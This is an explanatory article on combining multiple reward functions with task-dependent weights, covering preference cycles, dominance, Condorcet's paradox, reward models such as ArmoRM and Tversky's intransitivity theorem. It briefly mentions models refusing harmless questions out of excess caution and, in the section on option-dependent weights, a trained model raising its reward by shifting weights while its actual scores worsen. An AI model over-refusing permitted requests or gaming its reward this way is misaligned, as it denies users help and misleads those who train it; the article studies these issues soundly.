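# Combining several reward functions when their weights vary by task: when preferences stay consistent and when they cycle

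## What does it mean to combine rewards with weights, and what counts as inconsistent?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the designers, or a program they have trained, assign to each outcome. A single number is often a poor measure of what people want. A chatbot should be both helpful and safe, and a city's transport plan should be judged on its cost, fairness and effect on air quality. Multi-objective reinforcement learning treats each aim as a separate objective with its own reward function. Each option then has a list of scores, one for each objective, called its score vector.

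Lists, unlike numbers, have no complete order. If one reply is safer and another more helpful, the scores alone do not settle which is better. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual remedy, a "utility function" that turns each vector into a single number. The simplest such function is the weighted sum, which specialists also call linear scalarization. It multiplies each objective's score by a weight and adds up the results:

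R(x) = w₁r₁(x) + w₂r₂(x) + … + wₙrₙ(x)

Here x is an option, r₁ to rₙ are its scores and w₁ to wₙ are the weights. Fixed weights reduce the problem to an ordinary one with a single reward, so existing methods apply unchanged. But Vamplew and colleagues warn that a weighted sum may not capture what the designers wanted, and many researchers prefer nonlinear functions that still increase with every objective.

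Suppose a chatbot has drafted three replies to a request, and a scorer has marked each from 1 to 3 on safety, helpfulness and format. Reply a gets (3, 2, 1), reply b gets (1, 3, 2) and reply c gets (2, 1, 3). Each reply is best on one objective, second on another and worst on the third, so with equal weights all three total 6. Unequal weights break the tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests starting with 2 for safety, 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for format, because harmful content is a much worse failure than a mediocre answer. With those weights, reply a comes first.

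| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Format | Total with weights 1, 1, 1 | Total with weights 2, 1, 0.5 | Total with weights 0.5, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |

Weights work as exchange rates between rewards. If safety has a weight of 2 and helpfulness a weight of 1, a reply that loses one point of safety can make up for it with two points of helpfulness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* identifies this tradeoff as the problem with the method and suggests a safer alternative, which is to set a hard minimum for safety and maximize helpfulness among the replies that meet it. Weights also depend on the scale of each score. If safety were scored out of 30 instead of 3, a weight of 0.2 would have the same effect as the original weight of 2.

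### Why designers let the weights move

The formula allows the weights to change from one request to the next. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that fixed weights are too rigid. On a prompt that could easily draw out a dangerous reply, safety should count for a great deal, so that unsafe replies rank below safe ones. On a request for help with a mathematics problem, safety hardly matters, and helpfulness should decide. The last column of the table shows how such a shift can affect the ranking. If three answers to an arithmetic question had the same scores as a, b and c, weights of 0.5, 2 and 1 would put b first. The prompt is an example of a task, meaning the situation in which someone compares options. The task is settled before anyone scores the options.

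Wang and Xiong's group applied this principle in ArmoRM, a reward model, which is a program that scores replies in place of a human judge. ArmoRM predicts scores on 19 objectives, and a small neural network takes the prompt and outputs the weights, which are nonnegative and sum to one. On RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons between replies, ArmoRM scored 89.0, against 83.6 for the single-score reward model it was built on. The varying weights can't be credited with the whole gain, because ArmoRM also learned from ratings on each objective.

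Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Pragma-VL* about models that read images as well as text. They say that a fixed balance leads a model to refuse harmless questions out of caution, and also to comply with innocent-looking ones when the danger is in the accompanying picture. Their training data therefore vary the weights by query. For example, helpfulness gets all the weight when usefulness is the whole point, and each objective gets half when the query is neutral.

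### The vocabulary of consistency

When the weights change, it is harder to state what the system prefers, and the terms for doing so come from philosophy and economics. A preference relation specifies, for each pair of options, which is better or whether they are equally good. For example, the safety-heavy weights in the table give a relation in which a is better than c, c is better than b, and a is better than b.

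That relation is transitive, meaning that whenever it puts x over y and y over z, it also puts x over z. A preference cycle is the most obvious violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. A milder violation occurs when equality is not transitive, which can happen without a cycle of outright preferences. For example, a drinker might be given a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. If he cannot taste a single grain, he rates every neighbouring pair as equal, yet he clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

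One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. For example, a reply scoring (3, 3, 1) would dominate a, which scores (3, 2, 1). If higher scores are better, a rule that ranked a above that reply would be wrong whatever the weights. None of a, b and c dominates another, so dominance alone doesn't determine their order.

A menu is the set of options available on one occasion. Menu independence requires that the ranking of two options stay the same when other options are added or removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who violates this requirement. She politely takes nothing when the fruit basket holds only one last apple, but takes the apple when the basket also holds an orange. Economists and social choice theorists test for such violations with a condition called "property α", which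 requires that anyone willing to pick an option from a large menu also be willing to pick it from any smaller menu that contains it.

Erna is hardly irrational, though. Taking an apple and taking the last apple are different acts, and her choices are consistent if the descriptions of the options include that difference. The economist Amartya Sen objected to property α on similar grounds, citing cases in which the menu itself gives information about what an option is. Whether choices count as inconsistent therefore depends on what the description of each option includes, and this also applies to a chatbot's replies.

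The last requirement is dynamic consistency, which means that what an agent now wants its later self to do is what its later self will want to do. Suppose a person prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If she still weighs delays the same way on day 50, she will take the one apple then, even though she had wanted to wait for two, so her preferences are dynamically inconsistent.

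### Why one number per option rules out cycles

A rule that gives each option one fixed number and prefers the option with the higher number can never produce a cycle. If it preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x, then x's number would be higher than y's, y's higher than z's, and z's higher than x's, so x's number would be higher than itself. This holds whether the number is a weighted sum, a product of the scores, the worst score on any objective, or anything else. But the argument requires each option's number to stay the same regardless of which option it is compared with.

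The reverse also holds on a finite set of options. By a standard theorem in the lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, every relation that is transitive and complete (it leaves no pair unranked) comes from some assignment of numbers to the options. One such assignment scores each option by the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If x is better than y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as. The count for x also includes x itself, which the count for y leaves out, so x gets the higher number.

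Reward models for language models build on the single score. Since nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, developers show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a program that gives every reply a score for that prompt. The usual bridge between the scores and the answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In it, the chance that one option beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

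P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y)))

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring option a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it an 88 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, compare the resulting scores to the Elo ratings of chess players.

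In a Bradley–Terry model, the option with the higher score always has a better than even chance of winning, so there can be no cycle in which each option is more likely than not to beat the next. Munos and colleagues regard this as a limitation. They describe a population split into three groups of nearly equal size. One group prefers the second of three replies to the first, another prefers the first to the third, and the last prefers the third to the second. Each group is indifferent on all other pairs. If the groups are exactly equal, each of those preferences wins two thirds of the time, and together they form a cycle that a reward model cannot represent. By symmetry, the model gives all three replies the same score, and the slightest imbalance between the groups then determines which single reply training favours. Munos and colleagues propose instead a preference model, which takes both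 replies as input and outputs the chance that one beats the other. Because it doesn't score each reply separately, it can represent cycles in people's judgements.

### Condorcet's paradox with objectives as voters

Another way to combine objectives is by majority, which compares two options at a time and prefers the one that is better on more objectives. Among the three replies, majority prefers b to a (better on helpfulness and format), a to c (better on safety and helpfulness), and c to b (better on safety and format). These preferences form a cycle, even though the same scores tie at 6 under equal weights. In each comparison, the winner leads by one point on two objectives and trails by two points on the other. These differences cancel in a sum, but majority ignores their size and counts only how many objectives each reply wins.

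Each objective alone ranks the replies consistently: a, c, b on safety; b, a, c on helpfulness; and c, b, a on format. The cycle appears only when the rule combines these rankings. This is the paradox of voting that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, with objectives in place of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* discusses it in connection with Kenneth Arrow's more general result about combining rankings.

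The idea that one person with many criteria can face the same problem as a group of voters is also old. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that preferences based on numerous criteria would tend to be circular, and that utility theory could not reflect, even approximately, what people prefer in many economic situations. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, gives an example with three universities. From best to worst, they rank A, B, C on research; B, C, A on teaching; and C, A, B on outside impact. Someone who considers the criteria about equally important, and prefers whichever university is better on most of them, will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

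Nurmi does not consider this a lapse, because he thinks intransitive preferences may be quite reasonable when options have several dimensions. The philosopher Donald Davidson took the opposite view and compared preference to length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what a measurement in metres meant, and Davidson held that the same goes for "preferred to". Another argument for transitivity is that preferences are supposed to guide choice, and a cycle gives no guidance because every option in it loses to some other. Critics reply that guidance requires much less than full transitivity. That is true, but in the case of the three replies, the majority rule still gives a designer no way to pick the best one.

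### Five things the weights may depend on

Deciding by a majority of objectives discards the size of every difference, while a weighted sum keeps it. With fixed weights, a weighted sum gives each option a single number, so preferences can't cycle. If the weights vary, consistency depends on what they vary with, and there are five main possibilities.

1. The task. The prompt alone determines the weights, before any reply exists, as in ArmoRM, where the weighting network never sees the reply. Not every system that adapts to the query is so clean. In Wen and colleagues' data a language model attaches weights to each individual reply, and a later step shifts them towards the objective on which repeated annotations agree better, so two replies to one query can carry different weights.

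2. The pair compared. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), a man named Jay has to choose between jobs that differ in pay and in interest. He ignores a modest gap in pay but heeds a wide one, so the importance of money depends on which two jobs he has in front of him.

3. The levels already reached. *MATO* (2026) presents a method that keeps a running tally, while a language model writes, of how well the text so far serves each of a user's preferences, and gives more weight to the neglected ones. *JudgePanel* (2026) applies a similar idea during training, where the weight of each reward depends on how far its current average lies from a target.

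4. The menu. Many training methods sample a group of replies to one prompt and judge each reply relative to the group. One of them, GDPO, which *SAW* (2026) describes, rescales every objective's scores separately within the group before adding them. Dividing by the spread of scores in the group changes what a point on that objective is worth, so the effective weights depend on which replies the group happens to contain.

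5. The time or the history. *APEX* (2026), on training image generators, lets the weights change from one training step to the next. A human counterpart is the saver in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of dynamic choice, who always plans to put money aside for retirement and, each time the moment to do so comes close, prefers one more small indulgence.

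## Can preferences cycle if the weights depend only on the task?

Within a single task they cannot. Write wᵢ(t) for the weight of objective i in task t. While the task stays the same, the weights are constants, and each option has one total:

R(x, t) = w₁(t)r₁(x) + w₂(t)r₂(x) + … + wₙ(t)rₙ(x)

The resulting preferences are transitive, as they are under any rule that gives each option one fixed number. This holds even if a network produces absurd weights, as long as its only input is the task.

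The three replies from the previous section are scored on safety, helpfulness and format: a scores (3, 2, 1), b scores (1, 3, 2) and c scores (2, 1, 3). When the weights sum to one, a's lead over b is three times the safety weight, minus one, so a beats b exactly when safety has more than a third of the weight. Similarly, b beats c exactly when helpfulness has more than a third, and c beats a exactly when format does. A cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a would need all three weights to exceed a third, which is impossible because they sum to one.

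### Pooling comparisons from different tasks

That limit applies to each task separately, so comparisons from several tasks can form a cycle that no single task allows. Suppose a, b and c are now three chatbots, and each one's replies earn the scores above on every prompt. A designer gives one objective a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, and the favoured objective depends on the task.

| Task | Weights (safety, helpfulness, format) | Total for a | Total for b | Total for c |
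|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Arithmetic | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Data entry | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Every row is a consistent ranking. But a tester who compares a with b on household chemicals, b with c on arithmetic, and c with a on data entry will find that a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each by 2.7 to 1.3. If she discards the record of which task she used for each comparison, her results look like those of an irrational judge.

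The judge's preferences cycle only when the descriptions of the options leave out the task, so the judge has done nothing irrational. Chatbot a answering a question about bleach and chatbot a filling in a spreadsheet are different options, and there is no cycle once they are described that way. Similarly, Erna, the dinner guest who declined an apple because it was the last one, was consistent once the description of her options included that fact. A designer might still raise a separate objection, that trading safety for helpfulness at different rates in different tasks wastes some of both.

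Preferences can cycle when someone has to make one decision for all the tasks, such as which chatbot to buy. Whether they do depends on how she pools the comparisons. If she averages the totals over the tasks, each chatbot gets a single number, so no cycle can arise. In this example, that number is the weighted sum using the average weights, a third for each objective, and all three chatbots tie at 2.0. If she instead counts the tasks on which each chatbot wins, b beats a on two of the three, a beats c on two, and c beats b on two. This cycle is another case of Condorcet's paradox, with the tasks as voters, and it runs in the opposite direction to the tester's.

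### Which cycles are possible

Suppose the weights can be any positive numbers, chosen separately for each comparison, and no two options have identical scores. Then a given cycle is possible exactly when no option in it has to beat an option that dominates it.

If y dominates x, no cycle can include a step where x beats y. Dominance means that x scores no higher than y on any objective and lower on at least one, so x has a lower weighted sum than y for any positive weights.

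In the other direction, suppose that y does not dominate x. Since their scores differ, x is better on at least one objective, say by d points. Let L be the total number of points by which x trails on the objectives where it is worse. If the objective where x leads by d has a weight greater than L/d and every other objective has a weight of 1, x's weighted lead on that objective exceeds L, so x wins. Dividing all the weights by their sum makes them add up to one without changing the winner. Choosing weights this way for each step produces the whole cycle.

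Chatbot a leads b by two points on safety and trails by two in total on the other criteria, so if the other weights are both 1, a wins with any safety weight above 1. The weights of 0.8 were therefore much larger than necessary. With 0.34 on safety and 0.33 on each of the others, a beats b by 2.01 to 1.99. Giving the 0.34 to helpfulness in one of the remaining comparisons and to format in the other completes the cycle.

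A cycle can include a pair in which one option dominates the other, as long as the dominant one wins. If x = (3, 3), y = (2, 2) and z = (1, 4), then x beats y under any positive weights. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 put y over z, by 2.0 to 1.6, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 put z over x, by 3.4 to 3.0. The reverse cycle is impossible because y would have to beat x. An option that dominates all the others cannot be part of a cycle, because nothing beats it.

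Few designers allow such freedom. If the weights must stay within a range, the ranking of a pair is stable when the weighted difference between the two options keeps the same sign throughout the range. This is easy to check when each weight has a minimum and a maximum. The difference is linear in the weights, so a designer only needs to compute it at the corners of the range, where every weight is at its minimum or maximum.

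Limiting one weight may not be enough to prevent cycles. If safety always has a weight of at least 0.4, a beats b in every task. But with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, b beats c, and with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, c beats a, so the tester's cycle is still possible. If the designer also caps format at 0.3, a beats c in every task. Then only the order of b and c can vary, so pooled comparisons cannot produce a cycle.

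### Weights that depend on the option

Some systems compute the weights from the option itself. Each option still has a single total, whatever it is compared with, so preferences cannot cycle. But dominance can fail, meaning that an option that is better on every objective can get a lower total. Suppose that one reply scores (10, 2) and receives weights of 0.1 and 0.9, for a total of 2.8. Another scores (9, 1) and receives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, for a total of 8.2. The first reply loses despite being better on both objectives, although it would win by one point under any shared weights that sum to one. Training a model on such totals is also risky, because the model can increase its reward by shifting the weights while its scores get worse.

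*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics reward model of this kind. People compare two short recordings of a simulated robot, and the model learns to predict their choices. Four components, called experts, each score a recording, and a gating network weights their scores. The gating network computes the weights from the model's internal representation of the robot's states and actions, averaged over the recording, so the two recordings in a pair can receive different weights. Each recording still gets a single total, which goes into a Bradley–Terry model, so the predicted preferences don't cycle. But a recording could lose to one that all four experts score lower.

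Training adjusts the experts and the gate together to fit people's choices, so an expert's score has no agreed meaning apart from its weight. A violation of dominance therefore matters less here. It would be a plain error if a designer put the same gate on top of named objectives, such as safety and helpfulness.

Yuan and colleagues introduced the experts to handle annotators who judge by different criteria, but the gate receives no information about the annotator, so the model makes the same prediction for a pair whoever judges it. Even so, on six simulated walking and running tasks, robots trained with four experts averaged 84.3 on a standard scale, against 77.4 with a single expert. The gap was negligible when the labels came from 10 annotators and wide when they came from 100. This fits the idea that the experts accommodate disagreement between annotators, though they can do so only through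 features of the recordings.

### ArmoRM and the scores of different prompts

ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model that weighs 19 objectives, avoids the dominance problem by computing its weights from the prompt alone. Wang and colleagues started with an existing single-score reward model, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They froze it and trained one extra layer to predict ratings from eight datasets, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A gating network computes the weights from the language model's internal state at the last word or word fragment of the prompt. Because the language model processes text from left to right, the reply cannot change that state.

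Most of the 19 ratings rose with the length of the reply, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity score from each rating, choosing the multiple to remove the correlation. A reply with higher raw ratings on every objective, including verbosity, can therefore lose. This is intentional, and it means that dominance in ArmoRM has to be defined using the corrected scores.

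To train the gate, they used pairs of replies to the same prompt in which one reply was the preferred one. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, was

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_chosen − R_rejected)))]

where R is the weighted total and β is a scaling factor that started at 100 and changed during training. This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to totals that differ only slightly. At the starting value of β, a lead of 0.02 gives the chosen reply an 88 per cent chance of winning.

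On RewardBench, most of ArmoRM's gain over the single-score model came from two categories. The score rose from 65.1 to 76.8 on difficult chat comparisons and from 86.4 to 97.3 on reasoning. It rose less on safety, from 87.8 to 92.2, although safety was the example Wang and colleagues had used to argue for varying weights. On ordinary chat it fell slightly. ArmoRM's overall score of 89.0 nearly matched the 89.3 of a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

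The loss and the benchmark provide little information about how scores compare across prompts. The loss contains only the difference between two totals for the same prompt. In an ordinary reward model, adding 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt would leave every difference, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) also note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that preferences determine the scores only up to a constant shift.

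ArmoRM is somewhat better anchored, because its ratings share a scale and its weights must sum to one. But the gate can still move the totals for a prompt up or down without affecting the loss. Suppose two replies both score 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on code style, but score 0.6 and 0.4 on helpfulness. Weights of 0.4 on safety, 0.1 on code style and 0.5 on helpfulness give totals of 0.67 and 0.57. Swapping the safety and code style weights gives 0.43 and 0.33. The first reply leads by 0.10 either way, so the loss on this pair is the same for both sets of weights.

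The shift is harmless when someone samples several replies to one prompt and keeps the best. But if they instead keep every reply in a large collection that scores above 0.6, the shift determines whether they keep the better reply in this example. RewardBench cannot detect the problem, because each of its test items also compares two replies to a single prompt.

### Stating the task and getting a model to heed it

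A prompt often leaves part of the task unsaid. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. Pitis and colleagues cite studies in which annotators agreed on only about 65 per cent of comparisons. They propose settling the context first and then judging the replies given that context. If the context remains uncertain, a reply's value is its average over the possible contexts, weighted by each context's probability, which is the same rule that kept the chatbots from cycling.

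They also show how the errors of the two steps add up. The error in the estimated gap in value between two replies is at most the model's error when given the true context, plus the difference between the gaps it would estimate under the true and inferred contexts. Better guesses about the context therefore help only if the model compares replies accurately once it has the context.

To test that ability, Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which the preference between two replies reverses with the context. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply discusses nutrition and history, and the other discusses the economics of the pizza business. Which reply is better depends on whether the essay is for a nutrition class or a business competition. Pooling these judgements without their contexts would make the data look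 contradictory, because each reply would be rated both better and worse than the other.

Every model that Pitis and colleagues tested scored close to 50 per cent without the context, as the design intended. With a one-sentence criterion as context, models without special training agreed with the correct preference in 68 to 93 per cent of cases, and a model trained on such examples reached 98.5 per cent. When the context was a description of the user's situation, the models without special training scored 63 to 81 per cent and the trained one scored 96.2 per cent.

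Some models largely ignored instructions that contradicted their usual preferences. When the context asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor replies higher, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 Instruct still favoured the normally better reply in 86.5 per cent of cases on one benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo did so in 30.9 per cent. These models date from 2024, but the error is a general one. A reward model that disregards the task applies the same standard everywhere, so its preferences are transitive but wrong when the task calls for a different standard.

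### Prompt-dependent weights in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small network to infer the weights from the prompt, so that users don't have to supply them. For each prompt in a preference dataset, they score the reply that people preferred with a separate reward model for each objective, reasoning that this reply already balances the objectives well. A softmax function converts the scores into target weights, which are positive and sum to one. The network then learns to predict these targets from the prompt alone.

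The trained network satisfies the condition for transitivity within a task, but its targets are questionable. An objective on which almost every reply scores well will get a large weight even if it never affected which reply people chose, because the calculation leaves out the rejected reply. The targets also depend on the constant added to each reward model's scores, which preference data do not determine. If two reward models both give the preferred reply a score of 1, each objective gets half the weight at the softmax's standard setting. Adding 2 to every score from one model changes no comparison between replies, but it raises that objective's weight to 88 per cent.

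In their main test, Liu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on four objectives: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4, the model had a win rate of 63.5 per cent with inferred weights and 44.2 per cent with fixed equal weights. This gap overstates the benefit of varying the weights, because the equal-weights model did worse than a model trained only to imitate good answers, which scored 48.5 per cent. Two other methods that use no inferred weights scored 62.0 and 61.9 per cent.

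Liu and colleagues also give a theorem meant to show that adaptive weights are better. It assumes that each prompt has a true best set of weights and bounds how far each method falls short of that ideal. As printed, both bounds are lower bounds, and a lower bound that shrinks with more training data doesn't show that the shortfall itself shrinks. Most of the evidence for adaptive weights therefore comes from the experiments.

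Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, keep the user's weights on the rewards fixed and instead vary the weights used to blend models. They train one version of a language model for each objective, then adjust the blend to the text as the combined model writes. For a user who cares equally about two objectives, they find that the best blend for a safe prompt differs from the best blend for a risky one. On a summarization task, setting the blend equal to the user's weights lost up to 24.7 per cent of the attainable value. Kong and colleagues judge the results both by a weighted sum and by the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable score on any objective. With the user's weights fixed, either standard turns a given set of scores into one number, so comparisons pooled from different prompts cannot cycle if they all use the same standard and the options keep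 the same scores.

A rubric written separately for each prompt goes further than any of these systems, because the objectives change along with the weights. A rubric for a question about chest pain might award five points for telling the user to call an ambulance and one for plain wording, while a rubric for a poem might share no items with it. Among replies to one prompt, the points add up to a single number, so preferences can't cycle. But the rubric's author has to set the points before reading the replies. If she adjusts them to suit a particular batch, the weights depend on the replies being compared as well as the task. Across prompts, eight points for medical advice can't be compared with eight for a poem unless someone defines a common scale.

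### When people choose and when they match

Psychologists have found that people's weights also vary with the task, even when the tasks are only different ways of asking for the same preference. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) compared choosing with matching, in which a person fills in a missing figure to make two options equally good. One problem concerned road deaths in Israel, then about 600 a year. One safety programme would reduce them to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year, and another would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. Of the people asked to choose, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives.

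Other participants saw the same problem with one of the costs left blank, and the cost they filled in implied a preference. Someone who says that the more effective programme would be equally good at $40 million must prefer the cheaper programme when the more effective one costs $55 million. Only 4 per cent of the answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives, whereas most participants who chose directly between the two programmes preferred it. That programme costs an extra $43 million to save 70 more people, or about $614,000 each.

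Tversky and colleagues explained the result with a weighted sum whose weights depend on the task. The more important attribute, here the number of lives, gets more weight in choosing than in matching, which is called the prominence effect. In this model, choosing and matching each give a transitive ranking, and the contradiction appears only when someone combines the two rankings.

The effect also appears within the same individuals. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson and colleagues, 2022) reports preregistered experiments with 1,348 people, including members of the Swedish public and international experts on health-care priority setting. Participants first adjusted pairs of treatments until they considered both equally good, and later chose between them. If their weights had been the same in both tasks, neither treatment should have had a systematic advantage.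 But members of the public chose the treatment with the lower health risk over the cheaper one in 92 per cent of cases, and experts did so in 84 per cent.

In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people favoured the option that was better on the main attribute more often when they chose between options, or judged how strongly they preferred one, than when they matched options or put a monetary value on them. Results for rating scales fell in between. This is a reason for caution about reward models that learn from both ratings and choices, as ArmoRM does, although some of its ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that people give the main attribute more weight when the goal of the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

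Some researchers dispute that the weights change between tasks. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people to judge simple gambles, either by rating how attractive they were or by naming a buying price. The two methods produced different rankings, but contingent weighting did not fit the detailed pattern. A theory in which people combine the information by a different process in each task fit better. If that theory is right, a weighted sum with adjustable weights is the wrong model of what people do, though the warning against pooling answers from different tasks still applies.

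Gambles also provide the clearest human case of a cycle that comes from pooling. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) reports an experiment with two bets, one offering an 8/9 chance of $4 and the other a 1/9 chance of $40. When choosing between them, 71 per cent of participants took the likelier bet, but 67 per cent set a higher selling price on the bet with the larger prize. The answers of a person who does both seem to form a cycle: they prefer the likelier bet to the other bet, the other bet is worth its selling price to them, and that price is more than the likelier bet is worth to them.

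Tversky and his collaborators designed a procedure to separate true intransitivity from a mismatch between choosing and pricing. They found that the great majority of reversals came from the mismatch, especially from people overpricing the bet with the larger prize. Their explanation is that prizes and prices are both in dollars, so people give the prize more weight when they set a price. When the experimenters replaced the cash prizes with things such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the cinema, reversals fell by nearly half.

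## What happens if the weights depend on the two options being compared?

If the weights depend on which two options are being compared, preferences can cycle within a single task, even if the judge never changes her mind. This cannot happen when the weights depend only on the task. Jay's weights varied by pair when he compared jobs, because he considered pay only when the gap was wide.

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave such rules a general form, the additive difference model. To compare x with y, the judge finds the gap between them on each objective, applies a function to each gap, and adds up the results. She prefers x if the total is positive:

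φ₁(r₁(x) − r₁(y)) + φ₂(r₂(x) − r₂(y)) + … + φₙ(rₙ(x) − rₙ(y)) > 0

Each φᵢ is the difference function for objective i. It must be continuous and increasing, so that a bigger lead always counts for more. It must also satisfy φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ), so that a lead and a deficit of the same size cancel. Tversky let the judge convert each score into a subjective value before taking differences, and the scores in the formula can stand for those values.

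An objective's weight in a comparison is its contribution divided by the gap, φᵢ(δ)/δ. If φᵢ is a straight line through zero, the weight is constant and the model reduces to an ordinary weighted sum. If φᵢ is curved, the weight depends on the size of the gap.

On safety, helpfulness and format, the three chatbot replies score (3, 2, 1) for a, (1, 3, 2) for b and (2, 1, 3) for c. If each gap's weight equals its size, a two-point gap contributes 4 and a one-point gap contributes 1. Reply a leads b by two points on safety and trails by one on each of the other objectives, so it wins by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. Similarly, b beats c with a two-point lead on helpfulness, and c beats a with a two-point lead on format, which completes a cycle. If each gap instead contributes the square root of its size, the two one-point gaps outweigh the two-point gap in every comparison, and the cycle reverses.

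| Contribution of a gap | Weight on a one-point gap | Weight on a two-point gap | Total for a against b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its square | 1 | 2 | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | a beats b, b beats c, c beats a |
| The gap itself | 1 | 1 | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 | Three-way tie |
| Its square root | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 − 1 − 1 = −0.59 | b beats a, a beats c, c beats b |
| One point, whatever its size | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | b beats a, a beats c, c beats b |

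The last row is majority over objectives, which is not quite an instance of the model because its function jumps at zero. In the model, a dominant option always beats the option it dominates, because it has at least one positive contribution and no negative ones.

Some dependence on the pair is harmless, because multiplying all the weights in a comparison by the same positive number changes the margin but not the winner. In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) study a model of this type that divides the difference between two options' fixed totals by a measure of how unlike the options are. The division can make a choice less predictable, but it cannot reverse a preference. He and Natenzon prove that people's choices fit the model if and only if they satisfy a condition called moderate transitivity. For example, someone who chooses i over j 60 per cent of the time and j over k 80 per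 cent of the time must choose i over k more than 60 per cent of the time.

### Tversky's theorem

Tversky worked out when the additive difference model gives transitive preferences. The answer depends on the number of objectives:

- With three or more objectives, preferences are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, so that φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ for some positive number tᵢ.
- With two objectives, they are transitive if and only if the two functions are the same up to a change of unit, so that φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t.
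- With one objective, they are always transitive.

With one objective, the proof is easy because the option with the higher score always wins. With two, the proof uses ties. Suppose a lead of p points on the first objective exactly offsets a deficit of q points on the second. If the judge makes that trade twice, each step is a tie, so transitivity requires the start and end to tie. A lead of 2p must therefore offset a deficit of 2q. The same reasoning applies to any whole number of trades and to fractions of a trade, and continuity extends the result to the sizes in between. The exchange rate is therefore the same for gaps of every size, which is the condition φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ), with t = q/p.

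That condition is also sufficient. Under it, a lead on the first objective outweighs a deficit on the second exactly when t times the lead is larger than the deficit. A weighted sum with weights of t and 1 would give the same ranking, so curving both functions in the same way doesn't change which option wins. Curving only one of them can change the winner and create a cycle. Suppose gaps on the first objective contribute their squares and gaps on the second contribute their plain size. Then (0, 3) beats (1, 1.5), because its lead of 1.5 on the second objective outweighs the contribution of 1 from its deficit on the first, and (1, 1.5) beats (2, 0) for the same reason. But (2, 0) beats (0, 3) by 4 to 3.

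A third objective makes the condition much stricter. By the argument for two objectives, the difference functions must already be the same up to a change of unit, so they can be treated as a single function φ. Consider replies scoring (1, 1, 3), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1). The second reply gains one point on the first objective and loses one on the third, so it ties with the first reply. The third reply gains one point on the second objective and loses one on the third, so it ties with the second reply. Transitivity then requires the first and third replies to tie. The third leads by one point on two objectives and trails by two points on the other, so φ(1) + φ(1) must equal φ(2). For gaps of any size, the same reasoning gives

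φ(α) + φ(β) = φ(α + β)

and the only continuous functions that satisfy this equation are straight lines through zero. In other words, two small advantages must count for exactly as much as one advantage equal to their sum.

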